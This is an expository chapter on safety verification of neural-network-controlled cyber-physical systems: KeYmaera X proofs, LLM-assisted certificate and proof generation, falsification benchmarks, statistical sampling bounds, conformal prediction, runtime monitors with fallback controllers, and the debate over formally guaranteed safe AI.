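In KeYmaera X, the theorem prover for differential dynamic logic, a safety proof for a loop needs an invariant. The user supplies it and proves that it holds at the start, that one pass through the loop preserves it, and that it implies safety. Constants such as a car's braking power can stay symbolic, so one proof covers all their values.

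*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) introduces the method with a toy car. The car's position p must stay positive, and its controller picks a new velocity v at least once every T seconds. If the controller only picks velocities with p + Tv > 0, then p > 0 is a loop invariant, because the position stays between p and p + Tv until the next choice.

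This proof covers every controller that obeys the rule. To apply it to a neural network N, we only need to check that p + T · N(p) > 0 for every p > 0, which is a condition on a single pass through the network. The network N(p) = −0.5p satisfies this condition if T is 1 but not if T is 2.

Their real model has two cars in a single lane. The other car may accelerate or brake freely within its physical limits. The controlled car reacts at least once every T seconds, and its brakes may be weaker than the other car's. If the controlled car is behind, it must always be able to stop in time, even if the car ahead brakes as hard as possible.

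Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s, and the car ahead can brake at 6 m/s² while the controlled car is guaranteed only 5 m/s². The car ahead then needs 75 metres to stop and the controlled car needs 90, plus the 30 metres it travels during a reaction time of one second. The controlled car must therefore start braking unless the distance between the cars exceeds 45 metres plus a car's length.

Prebet and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that a controller that follows such rules never causes a collision, however long the trip. They then trained a network to select between braking, idling and accelerating, and used their tool NCubeV to check whether it follows the rules in every state that satisfies the invariant. After 3.6 hours, NCubeV had found 14,917 regions of inputs where the network breaks a rule. The car controlled by the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 simulations in which the car ahead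 braked hard. Adding a monitor that brakes whenever the network selects an unsafe action reduced the crashes to zero, as did a shield that replaces unsafe actions with the network's best-rated safe one.

A second, smaller network, trained with more emergency braking in its training runs, had no crashes in 1,000 simulations, but NCubeV still found 11,059 regions where it breaks the rules. Simulations from these regions led to 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with a braking car ahead. The proof of safety applies to the model and to any controller that obeys the model's rules, but neither network obeys them on its own.

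### Invariants and proofs written by language models

The hard part of all these methods is finding the invariant or certificate. Language models have become good at generating candidates, and a wrong candidate does no harm as long as a sound checker rejects it.

Taheri and colleagues tested this on 100 systems with up to eight variables, 68 of which also needed a controller. With a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 found valid certificates for 41 systems and ChatGPT-4o for 17. They then added a database of solved examples and a loop that tests each suggestion on 5,000 points, passes it to a solver and returns any counterexample to the model. The totals rose to 90 and 46. Both models are now old, and some of the systems are very easy. In one, each step divides the state's distance from the origin by 100, so a circle is an obvious invariant.

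Ren and Zhao instead trained a small, 0.6-billion-parameter model on 100,000 artificial examples. They built each example backwards, choosing a polynomial B first and then a law under which B never increases. The table shows how often each method found a certificate on 1,000 new systems from the same generator. PENBMI is a numerical solver that searches for B and the multipliers together.

| Variables | Language model | FOSSIL 2.0 | PENBMI |
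|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6% | 95.2% | 54.8% |
| 3 | 61.6% | 73.9% | 38.8% |
| 4 | 50.8% | 41.7% | 24.8% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 24.3% | 27.2% |
| All | 61.0% | 58.7% | 36.4% |

The model has a large advantage on systems with four and five variables. With five, it takes 4 seconds on average, compared with 35 for FOSSIL. But every test system was constructed to have a polynomial certificate, and the model was trained on systems of the same type. A real plant may not have such a certificate.

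*LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 to write complete proof scripts for KeYmaera X. The prover runs each script and reports where it fails, then GPT-5 summarizes the lessons from its attempts and tries again. This method proved all five case studies, none of which KeYmaera X's own automation can prove. Without the summaries, it proved only two. A human expert had taken three days to prove one of the five, a coolant system for a nuclear plant, while the automated search took 47 minutes and cost about $7.

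In another case study, a forest department must keep predators and prey above minimum numbers forever but can add animals only at unpredictable times. The populations follow ẋ = ax − bxy for the prey and ẏ = dxy − gy for the predators, with an equilibrium at x = g/d and y = a/b. If neither population starts above its equilibrium value, the department can top both up to equilibrium, where they stay until it can next add animals. GPT-5 found this strategy, along with a 49-line proof and a loop invariant stating that both populations remain between their minimum and equilibrium values.

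Kabra and colleagues also used GPT-5 to guess control rules and any missing starting conditions, and checked each guess. This worked for four of the five systems, while the only earlier tool general enough for the task solved none.

A language model combined with a sound checker is an algorithm, so undecidability means it must fail to prove some safe linear hybrid automata safe, as every other sound method does. Random choices in the model's output don't help, because another program could try all of them in turn. Without a checker, the model would sometimes give a wrong answer or none.

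The checker alone determines which systems have an acceptable proof, and a program that tries every possible text would eventually find each proof. A language model can only shorten this search, but the difference is enormous, since even ten options per line give 10⁴⁹ possible 49-line scripts.

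## What do simulation and sampling guarantee?

Flowpipes and certificates require equations for the whole control loop, but engineers often have only a simulator that produces one run at a time, perhaps with a large neural network inside it. They can use the simulator to search for a run that violates the requirement (falsification), or to sample runs at random and estimate how often violations occur.

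Chen and Sankaranarayanan write that falsification has been more successful in industry than methods that try to prove safety. An engineer can replay a violating run and look for the cause.

### Measuring how close a run comes to a violation

Falsification tools usually state requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), which can express conditions such as "the level stays below 20 cm for the next four seconds". Each run gets a number, its robustness, which is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if it violates it. (An earlier section called a *system* robust if noise can't make it unsafe. Here the word describes a single run.)

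Suppose a simulator gives these water levels:

| Time (s) | Level (cm) | 20 − level | Level − 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 8 | −4 |
| 1 | 15 | 5 | −1 |
| 2 | 19 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 17 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 13 | 7 | −3 |

The robustness of "the level is always at most 20" is 1, the smallest number in the third column, because the requirement must hold even at the worst moment. The robustness of "the level is at least 16 at some time" is 3, the largest number in the last column, because the requirement only has to hold at the best moment. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" changes the sign, so the two requirements joined by "and" have robustness 1.

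Falsification then becomes a minimization problem. The tool varies the inputs, simulates, and stops when the robustness falls below 0. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. Each input is described by seven throttle values and three brake values spread over 50 seconds, so the tool searches a ten-dimensional box. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the speed peaks at 119.6 within the 20 seconds and the robustness is 0.42. With full throttle throughout, the speed reaches 120.2 and the robustness is −0.21, so the speed limit is violated.

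The minimization is rarely this easy. Robustness has kinks and local minima, and a quantity on a large scale can mask changes in one on a small scale. One benchmark requires that if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the car stays below a speed of 35 for the first four seconds. A violating run must keep the engine slow and still get the car above 35. The robustness is either the engine's peak minus 3,000 or 35 minus the car's peak speed, whichever is larger. If the peaks are 3,200 rpm and 30, these numbers are 200 and 5, so the robustness is 200. Making the car faster doesn't change it until the engine's peak is within 5 rpm of the limit.

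### Results from the 2026 competition

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight falsification tools. Each tool had ten trials per requirement, usually with up to 1,500 simulations per trial. The inputs were constant between fixed switching times. The table shows how many trials found a violation and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in the successful trials. A dash means no result.

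| Requirement | Random inputs | ATheNA | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) |
| Car stays in fourth gear for 2.5 s after shifting into it | 10 (48) | 10 (119) | 10 (23) | 10 (40) | 10 (161) |
| Car stays below 50 for 8 s if the engine is slow | 10 (472) | 9 (294) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) |
| Neural controller settles a magnet at its target | – | 1 (305) | – | 5 (809) | 10 (170) |
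| Last two of five cars regularly regain a safe gap | 0 | 1 (557) | 8 (44) | 8 (523) | – |

The tools work differently. ATheNA adds hints that an engineer writes by hand for each requirement. CRLFal trains a neural network by reinforcement learning to choose inputs, using at most 100 simulations. ForeSee reduces the scale problem by measuring some parts of a formula and treating others as true or false. GLLMPro uses GPT-5 to generate inputs. Khandait and colleagues declare no winner, and the table supports this. GLLMPro finds the speeding car at the first attempt but needs more simulations than random inputs do to find the gearbox violation.

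A language model can find a violation on the first attempt because it can use the meaning of a signal name such as "throttle", whereas a numerical optimizer receives only ten unnamed numbers and has no information before the first simulation. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give GPT-5 mini the signal names, the requirement, past outputs and the moment that determined each run's robustness. Their tool ranks first on 14 of 21 requirements against the 2025 competitors, and on six of them it finds a violation with a single simulation in every trial. On four others it never finds one within the limit of 100 simulations per trial. The benchmarks have also been public for years, so the model's training data may have included descriptions of them.

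Language models can propose whole traffic scenes as well. In *Testing Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Large-Language Models*, Zheng, Mok and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to turn the Texas traffic handbook into scenarios for a driving simulator. In these scenarios, one driving system failed to stop at a stop sign, another hit the vehicle ahead, and a third didn't react to a pedestrian. They note that current testing methods still give no formal assurance of safety.

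We learn very little about whether a system is safe when a search finds no violation. In one benchmark, a recurrent neural network controls a steam condenser, whose pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. No tool that took part in 2026 found a violation. But Khandait (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025*, reports that the tool FReaK, which did not take part in 2026, had found one in all ten of its trials the year before, with an average of 45 simulations.

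A reported violation is much easier to check because the organizers can simulate the input again. They could not confirm some violations reported by FalCAuN, a tool that samples the signals only at discrete times and can miss what happens between them.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Statistical model checking draws simulation runs at random, so that finding no violation gives an upper bound, at a stated confidence level, on the probability of a violation. The runs must be independent, and the method needs a probability distribution over initial states, disturbances and other uncertain quantities.

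Suppose a run fails with probability p. The probability that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.001 or more, this is at most 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 0.05 when

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

If 2,995 runs produce no failures, they show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The 95 percent means that if the failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, at most 5 percent of such experiments would finish without a failure. Raising the confidence to 99 percent takes 4,603 runs. An experiment designed to tolerate one failure needs about 4,740 runs for 95 percent confidence. The engineer has to fix the number of runs in advance or use a sequential test, which is designed for stopping early, because adding runs until the result looks good invalidates the calculation.

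To estimate a failure probability rather than bound it, we can use Hoeffding's inequality. If p̂ is the share of failures among n runs, then

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, we need 2e^(−0.0002n) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 40 / 0.0002, or 18,445 runs. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of runs required.

Neither number depends on how many variables the system has. A simulator with a million variables needs as many runs as the water tank, although each run takes longer. This is an advantage over the grids in an earlier section, which became impractical at about seven variables.

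Rare failures are the main difficulty. An estimate with an error of 0.01 is useless when the failure rate is near one in a million, so the next table is based on estimates within 10 percent of the true rate, using the normal approximation.

| Failure rate | Clean runs to show it is lower | Runs to estimate it within 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 38,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 384,000 |
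| 1 in a million | 3 million | 384 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 384 billion |

At one second per run, three billion runs would take a single computer about 95 years.

Chen and Sankaranarayanan simulated a system with only four modes and three variables 5,000 times, using random initial states and disturbances, and just six runs reached one of the modes. At that rate, 100 runs would have an 89 percent chance of missing that mode. In a more realistic system, nearly 100 million random simulations missed a violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily. That many clean runs show, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than about 3 in 100 million random runs fail, but a system with such a low failure rate can still be unsafe.

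The distribution of inputs can matter more than the number of runs. In the competition, random inputs never made the car exceed 120 in ten trials of 1,500 simulations each. These 15,000 runs imply that fewer than about 1 in 5,000 random inputs violate the limit. But holding the throttle down violates it every time. Random inputs almost never do this, because each throttle and brake value is drawn separately.

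Choosing the requirement after looking at the data also invalidates the calculation. If an engineer wants to pick from 1,000 candidate requirements, the bound has to hold for all of them at once. Dividing the 5 percent chance of error among them raises the required number of clean runs from 2,995 to 9,899. *Probabilistic Verification of Black Box Systems* (Blohm, 2025) derives sample sizes that cover every specification in a chosen class, so the engineer doesn't need new samples for each one.

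Some 95 percent bounds are less reliable than these. The tool Part-X fits a statistical model to the robustness values it has sampled and uses that model to estimate the share of violating inputs. For the gap between the last two cars, its 95 percent upper bound on this share is 0, although CRLFal and ForeSee each found violations in eight of ten trials. For a gearbox requirement, Part-X's bound is also 0, even though the tool itself found violations in all ten trials. Khandait and colleagues don't analyse these results in depth.

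### Why undecidability doesn't prevent this

No algorithm can approximate the probability of eventually reaching a bad state for hybrid systems in general, as an earlier section showed. Statistical model checking avoids this problem by limiting the length of each run and accepting a stated chance of error.

Limiting the length of each simulation ensures that it ends with an answer. Without a limit, a simulation that has found no failure after a million steps might find one at the next step. Accepting some errors would not remove the need for a limit. If a randomized algorithm could answer the unbounded question correctly more than half the time, a program could try every outcome of its random choices and take the majority answer, which would decide an undecidable problem.

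A time limit alone isn't enough either, because it doesn't limit the number of jumps, so the simulator must also cap those. The reachability problem is to decide whether *any* run fails, while sampling estimates how likely a failure is. For example, the automaton with one stopwatch has to guess half of a clock's value exactly. If its program performs an increment, a random run makes the right guess with probability 0, so sampling finds no run that reaches the STOP mode, whether or not the program halts.

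*Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* (Phan, Paoletti and colleagues, 2018) applies the same kind of statistics to a neural network that predicts whether a state can lead to a bad one within a time limit. The network classifies a state in about a millisecond, fast enough to monitor a running system. On six benchmarks, the best networks classified 99.25 to 99.98 percent of test states correctly, and after tuning they wrongly classified at most 0.15 percent as safe. At that rate, a monitor that makes ten checks a second could still miss up to 54 dangerous states an hour, if the states in operation resemble the test states.

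### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past prediction errors to bound the next one. Suppose a model predicts a tank's level for the next 60 seconds. An engineer compares its predictions with 99 recorded trajectories and notes the largest error in each. If the 95th smallest of these errors is 0.4 cm, the next trajectory will stay within 0.4 cm of its prediction for the whole minute with probability at least 95 percent.

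If the new trajectory comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it is among the 95 smallest with probability 95/100 (ties can only raise this probability). In general, with n recorded trajectories and a permitted failure probability δ, the bound is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉-th smallest error. This proof requires no assumptions about the physics or the prediction model.

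Using the largest error over the whole minute matters because bounding each second separately and dividing the 5 percent among the 60 seconds would take at least 1,199 recorded trajectories instead of 99.

The same bound can make an unreliable reachable set useful. An engineer can compute a flowpipe for a learned model of the tank and widen every set in it by 0.4 cm. The widened flowpipe contains the next real trajectory with a probability of at least 95 percent, whereas an ordinary flowpipe contains every trajectory of the system it describes.

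*pacSTL* (2025) combines such sets with STL. It starts with "probably approximately correct" reachable sets learned from data, which contain at least a stated share of the behaviour with a stated confidence. It then computes the lowest and highest robustness within those sets. If the set contains levels from 17 to 19 cm, the requirement "at most 20 cm" has a robustness between 1 and 3, so it holds throughout the set. If the set extends to 21 cm, the robustness can be as low as −1, so the requirement may or may not hold. The paper applies this method to a quadrotor flight and an encounter between ships.

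The 95 percent is an average over starting states. A controller that always works from 95 percent of them and always fails from the rest can meet the guarantee, so meeting it does not mean the controller is likely to work from a given starting state.

The rank argument requires the trajectories to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent runs under the same conditions meet this requirement. The method treats each whole trajectory as one observation because successive moments of a single run are not exchangeable.

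A change in conditions breaks this assumption. Suppose the largest errors follow the absolute value of a zero-mean Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2 cm, so that 95 percent are below about 0.39 cm. If a worn valve doubles the standard deviation, only 67 percent of new errors stay below that bound, and the old data would not reveal the change. The controller can also cause such a change. If a car brakes whenever its predicted region touches a pedestrian, pedestrians may start to behave differently from those in the recorded data.

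The guarantee drops by at most the largest change in any event's probability. If no event's probability changes by more than 3 percentage points, the 95 percent guarantee falls to 92 percent at worst. That 3-point limit still has to be justified, and the recorded trajectories alone can't do that.

### Calculating the probability instead

StarV, a tool from 2025, can calculate the probability of failure for some neural control loops without drawing samples. It extends the star sets described earlier, whose coefficients must satisfy linear inequalities. In a probabilistic star, or ProbStar, the coefficients also follow a Gaussian distribution (Tran, 2025, *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*). The probability of the star is the probability that its coefficients satisfy the inequalities.

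A single ReLU with input x = 0.5 + a, where a is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, splits the star at a = −0.5. The part with a positive input has probability 0.691, and the part that the ReLU sets to zero has probability 0.309. If outputs above 2 are bad, the bad part is a > 1.5, which has probability 0.067. If only outputs above 6.5 are bad, the probability is about 10⁻⁹. The calculation is no harder, but sampling would need about a billion runs on average to see one failure.

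Over several steps, StarV collects all the stars that satisfy a temporal formula and calculates the probability of their union. The stars can overlap, so adding their probabilities would count some behaviour more than once. The exact calculation therefore subtracts the probabilities of overlaps between pairs, adds back those of triples, and so on. In Tran's example of a car with a neural cruise controller, the temporal formula describes a run in which the distance to the car ahead becomes unsafe at some time up to T and stays unsafe for five more steps.

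| T | Calculated probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.37 × 10⁻⁹ to 3.41 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 20 | 0.01902 to 0.01907 |
| 30 | 0.0121 to 0.0125 |

The first result shows the advantage over sampling, which would need roughly 300 million runs on average to produce one such event. The last result is puzzling because anything that happens by time 20 has also happened by time 30, so the probability can't fall as T grows. Unless the set-up changed between the rows, at least one of these ranges doesn't contain the exact probability.

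Like other methods that use exact star sets, this one also has the problem that each ReLU can double the number of sets. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) instead computes lower and upper bounds on the probabilities of a network's outputs and refines them step by step, so a user can stop when the bounds are close enough.

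### The guarantees compared

The table compares these methods with the proofs of the previous two sections. Every entry assumes that the model or the data are right.

| Method | What it needs | What a good result establishes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | A simulator | If it finds a violation, the model is unsafe | If it finds none, the model may still be unsafe |
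| 2,995 clean random runs | A simulator and a distribution | The failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence | Rarer failures, later failures, a different distribution |
| Conformal prediction | Exchangeable trajectories | The next trajectory stays in a region with probability at least 95% | Failure from particular starting states, changed conditions |
| Probabilistic stars | Equations, a piecewise-linear network, Gaussian uncertainty | A failure probability for a limited time | Later failures, a different distribution |
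| Flowpipe | Equations and a range of initial states | No run fails within the time limit | Later failures |
| Certificate | Equations and a certificate | No run ever fails | Nothing within the model |

Different parts of one system may need different methods, such as a certificate for the braking logic and random tests for the camera network. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for combining such evidence.

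## What does a proof about the model say about the deployed system?

A proof about a model carries over to the deployed system only if the system behaves as the model describes, and no proof about the model can establish that. This limit is separate from undecidability. The water tank model from the first section can be verified with a few lines of arithmetic, but the real tank can run dry if its valve sticks and takes three seconds to turn instead of the two the model assumes. Conversely, a two-counter program on a computer matches its model almost perfectly until the memory runs out, but there may be no known proof of whether it halts.

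A model that allows a range of values covers more real systems. The tank stays safe with any valve delay up to 2.25 seconds, so an engineer can prove safety for every delay up to 2.2 seconds instead of assuming it is exactly two. But only measurement can show that the real valve never takes longer than 2.2 seconds.

In *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*, a survey of 186 studies, Khan, Beena and colleagues (2026) write that a real system never behaves exactly like the equations in its simulations. Engineers estimate quantities such as mass and drag, and the true values drift as payloads change, parts wear and batteries run down.

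### What a guarantee assumes

An earlier section proved that a small neural network keeps a tank's level between 8 and 20 cm at every control step, if it starts in that range. The proof relies on at least five assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plant model: the drain removes 3 cm per second | A damaged drain removes 4.5 cm | The pump adds at most 4 cm per second, so the tank empties |
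| Sensor: the reading is correct | It is 7 cm too high | The level settles at 7 cm instead of 14 |
| Environment: nothing else adds water | Someone pours in 8 cm when the level is 14 | The level is 22 cm |
| Timing: the network runs once a second | It runs every five seconds | From 20 cm, the pump stays off for five seconds and the level falls to 5 cm |
| Arithmetic: the network computes with exact numbers | The chip rounds the pump rate to a whole number | The level stays in range but can stop anywhere between 13 and 15 cm |

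Rounding does no harm to safety here, but it breaks a different claim, that the level always approaches 14 cm.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give this dependence a general form. An abstract guarantee Ĝ is a property of a model m and the data x used to build or check it. An operational guarantee G is a property of a real system w in its environment e. An assumption A connects them:

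(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G),

where u stands for all four together and ⊨ means "satisfies". If A is false, the proof of Ĝ is still correct, but G no longer follows from it.

A review of 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance, published between 2014 and 2024, collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. It labelled each assumption with one or more subjects. About 54 percent of the labels concern the model, such as its structure or how well it fits the plant, and only 8.5 percent concern sensing and perception. Safety is the most common guarantee, yet the papers seldom state how reliable perception must be for it to hold. They also rarely state assumptions specific to neural networks, and usually treat a network as another function in the model.

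These figures count what the papers state, so they don't directly show how many assumptions are missing. A paper about a system without a camera, for example, needn't mention perception. Li and colleagues also note that some assumptions about timing and perception are hidden inside larger models, and they left real-time scheduling out of the survey. Still, the omissions matter, because an engineer can't test an assumption that nobody has written down. One paper in the survey does better by proving safety on the condition that at most k measurements are missing in any window of m, which anyone can check against the sensor's log.

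Sometimes only testing on hardware reveals a false assumption. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for grasping space debris. Its developers checked the arm against 20 requirements using proofs, simulations and a physical testbed. The limits of the physical hardware caused problems for some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

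### What counts as a pedestrian?

Suppose a car must brake whenever a pedestrian is ahead. This rule refers to people and distances, but the car's camera network receives pixels. Verifying the network against the rule would require a formula that determines from the pixel values whether an image shows a pedestrian. Nobody has such a formula, and if one existed, it could replace the network.

The network-verification competition described earlier avoids this problem because a person supplies the correct answer for each original image and the proof covers only images very close to it. But nearly every image a car's camera takes on the road will lie outside the small regions around the original images.

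A safety proof for the whole car therefore usually assumes that perception meets some standard, for example that the software reports every pedestrian within 40 metres and locates each one to within half a metre. Engineers can then verify the planner and the brakes under that assumption, but only data can support the assumption itself, as with the camera that estimated the tank's level in an earlier section.

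Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe what happens if the assumption fails. Perception software may output a scene graph, a structured list of objects and their relations. If a pedestrian is missing from the graph, the planner's reasoning can be formally correct but based on a scene that doesn't match the real one. They recommend that perception software report its uncertainty, and output "unknown" when it can't determine an answer. This helps when the network reports high uncertainty, for example by letting the car slow down, but not when it misses a pedestrian with high confidence.

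### Splitting the argument into contracts

The parts of a car need different kinds of evidence, so it makes sense to give each part its own contract, like the one that replaced the tank's network in an earlier section. An assume-guarantee contract states what a component assumes about its surroundings, A, and what it guarantees, G. A run satisfies the contract if A ⇒ G is true, so the component may violate G if A is false.

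Contracts can also be probabilistic. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. For example, if each holds with probability at least 99 percent, both hold with probability at least 98 percent. If the evidence for each contract is independent, the confidence levels multiply, so two results at 99.9 percent confidence give a joint result at 99.8 percent confidence.

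ScenicProver, the tool by Vin and colleagues, does these calculations and records which evidence supports which claim. In their main case study, an automatic emergency braking system must keep a minimum distance from the car ahead. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The manufacturers guarantee that the radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, at least two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is too.

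| Part | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | It brakes fully whenever the measured distance is too short | Proof |
| Median filter | Its output is accurate if the radar and laser are | Proof |
| Radar and laser | They are accurate under their rated conditions | Assumption |
| Speedometer | It is accurate | Assumption |
| Brakes | Full braking slows the car by a set amount in at least 99 percent of cases | Assumption |
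| Distance estimate in other conditions | It is accurate | Simulation |

Both sensor conditions hold in 35 percent of the scenes, so those scenes need no simulation. Vin and colleagues spent all eight hours of testing on the other 65 percent. They found that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59 percent, at 99.8 percent confidence. Testing the system as a whole for the same time gave a lower bound of 91.55 percent. ScenicProver gave a higher bound than that after 15 minutes.

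The improvement depends on the manufacturers' guarantees being true. The bound is also far too weak for a real car, since it allows for a violation in about 1 of 18 runs. The simulated camera adds Gaussian noise to the true distance instead of using a neural network, so the case study avoids the problem of defining a pedestrian. Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

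In the other case study, a drone flies along a wall in the wind. Its sensors and motors are within their rated conditions in 53 percent of the scenes, so only 47 percent need simulation, and the same eight hours cover about twice as many scenes. The upper bound on the probability of failure falls from 0.39 to 0.19 percent, at 99.9 percent confidence. The proofs for the braking system took a lot of manual work, whereas Claude Code wrote the proofs for the drone in a few minutes. The proof assistant Lean checked both sets.

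### A monitor and a fallback controller

Evidence gathered before deployment can't cover every situation. Baras, Damera and colleagues (2026), in *IDDMBSE*, observe that formal models lose fidelity to the software that runs on a robot. They therefore combine proofs and simulation tests with monitors that raise an alarm if the robot violates a requirement during operation.

A monitor can also intervene. In the Simplex architecture, a learned controller normally runs the system, and a much simpler controller with a proof of safety stands by as a fallback. The monitor needs a region of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe forever. In each control period, it does the following:

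1. It takes the measured state, with its error bounds, and the action that the learned controller proposes.
2. It computes a set that encloses every state the system could reach before the next period.
3. If the whole set lies in the fallback's safe region, it allows the action. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

Suppose an unknown network controls the tank's pump, the level must stay between 8 and 20 cm, and the sensor is accurate to within 0.5 cm. The fallback runs the pump at exactly 3 cm per second, which matches the drain and holds the level still. If the sensor reads 10 cm and the network outputs a pump rate of 2 cm per second, the level a second later would be between 8.5 and 9.5 cm, so the monitor allows it. If the network's output would turn the pump off, the level would be between 6.5 and 7.5 cm, so the fallback takes over.

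If the level starts in the safe range, it stays there, because every action the monitor allows keeps it in range and the fallback doesn't change the level. This argument applies to any network because it never refers to the network's weights. It also doesn't require determining whether the network's own loop would ever reach a bad state, which is undecidable in general. It requires only a small calculation each second and a single proof about a controller chosen to be easy to verify. In the neural car from an earlier section, a monitor of this general kind eliminated all crashes in simulation.

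The monitor relies on the same plant model and sensors as any other proof. If the drain actually removes 4.5 cm per second, neither the monitor's prediction nor the fallback is correct. If a pedestrian is missing from the scene graph, the monitor detects nothing in the car's path. The monitor also has to finish its calculation within the control period. A rough enclosure is quicker to compute but causes more unnecessary interventions.

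Some systems have no obvious fallback. A car can usually brake, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone for inspecting underground mines that retraces its path and lands if it loses its signal. Its developers had to show that this manoeuvre was acceptably safe. They also describe an underwater vehicle that follows pipes in currents its designers only partly know. Its developers use reachability calculations during the mission to account for this uncertainty.

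### Foundation models

A foundation model, such as a language model or a model that interprets images, is a large model trained on broad data and used for many tasks. These models increasingly help robots and vehicles perceive and plan. Zheng and colleagues' October 2026 paper is a research agenda for making these systems safe. It is based partly on discussions at a seminar in Japan and doesn't report new experiments.

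They advise against trying to prove a whole foundation model correct. The models are too large and open-ended, and it is often unclear what "correct" would mean. They recommend verifying the parts around the model for which somebody can state a precise requirement:

- the contracts between components, and small guardrails that check what passes from one to the next
- the conversion of neural outputs into scene graphs and other structured descriptions
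- the planner's reasoning about these descriptions
- any code or specification that a foundation model writes, which a separate tool can check
- the monitor and the fallback controller

The foundation model can then suggest what a system should do without directly controlling it. Direct verification of foundation models comes last in the plan and starts with small models that have narrow tasks.

This is a sensible division of labour, but the conversion step remains a problem. A checker can confirm that a scene graph includes every object the network reported. It would need the missing definition of a pedestrian to confirm that the graph includes every object in the street. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say testing will still be necessary where nobody can prove that a description matches the physical world.

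### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs of safety for AI systems far more capable than a pump controller. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a programme called "guaranteed safe AI", with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification in the world model. One of their proposed applications is a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that the risk of harmful use stays below a set bound.

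In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson argues that such proofs will not be available for the most serious threats in the near term. For example, engineers used formal verification on the computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. This ruled out certain design errors but proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites figures that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

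Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that predicting exactly whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body over years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require data about its starting state, and a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, a millionth of the whole, takes up 1.4 petabytes.

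Even with a perfect model, the user of a DNA machine would have to know that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, with no defects or hidden changes. A person using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the hardware. Dickson concludes that proofs about physical systems would need to be accompanied by continuous inspections.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that the biology alone would take about a thousand years of progress. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for AI safety work, partly because systems restricted to such tasks couldn't compete with generally capable AI.

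Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark had argued for provably safe AI before Dalrymple's group did. Omohundro replied to Dickson that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday phenomena. Engineers have reliable models built on that theory, and researchers are translating some of them into Lean. Omohundro also cited predictions that AI would prove theorems at a PhD level by 2026.

AI has now passed that level, which removes one obstacle to the programme. But a proof assistant can't check whether a model matches the world, however good the AI that writes the proofs is. And knowing the laws of physics doesn't give us a model of the human body that a computer can run.

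Omohundro's point about engineering is more persuasive. Bridge engineers use simple models with generous margins, like the over-approximations in earlier sections, rather than simulating every atom. Similarly, a DNA machine could make only sequences on an approved list, and a proof that its software follows the list would require no model of the body. Biologists would still have to decide which sequences belong on the list, and somebody would have to prevent tampering with the machine.

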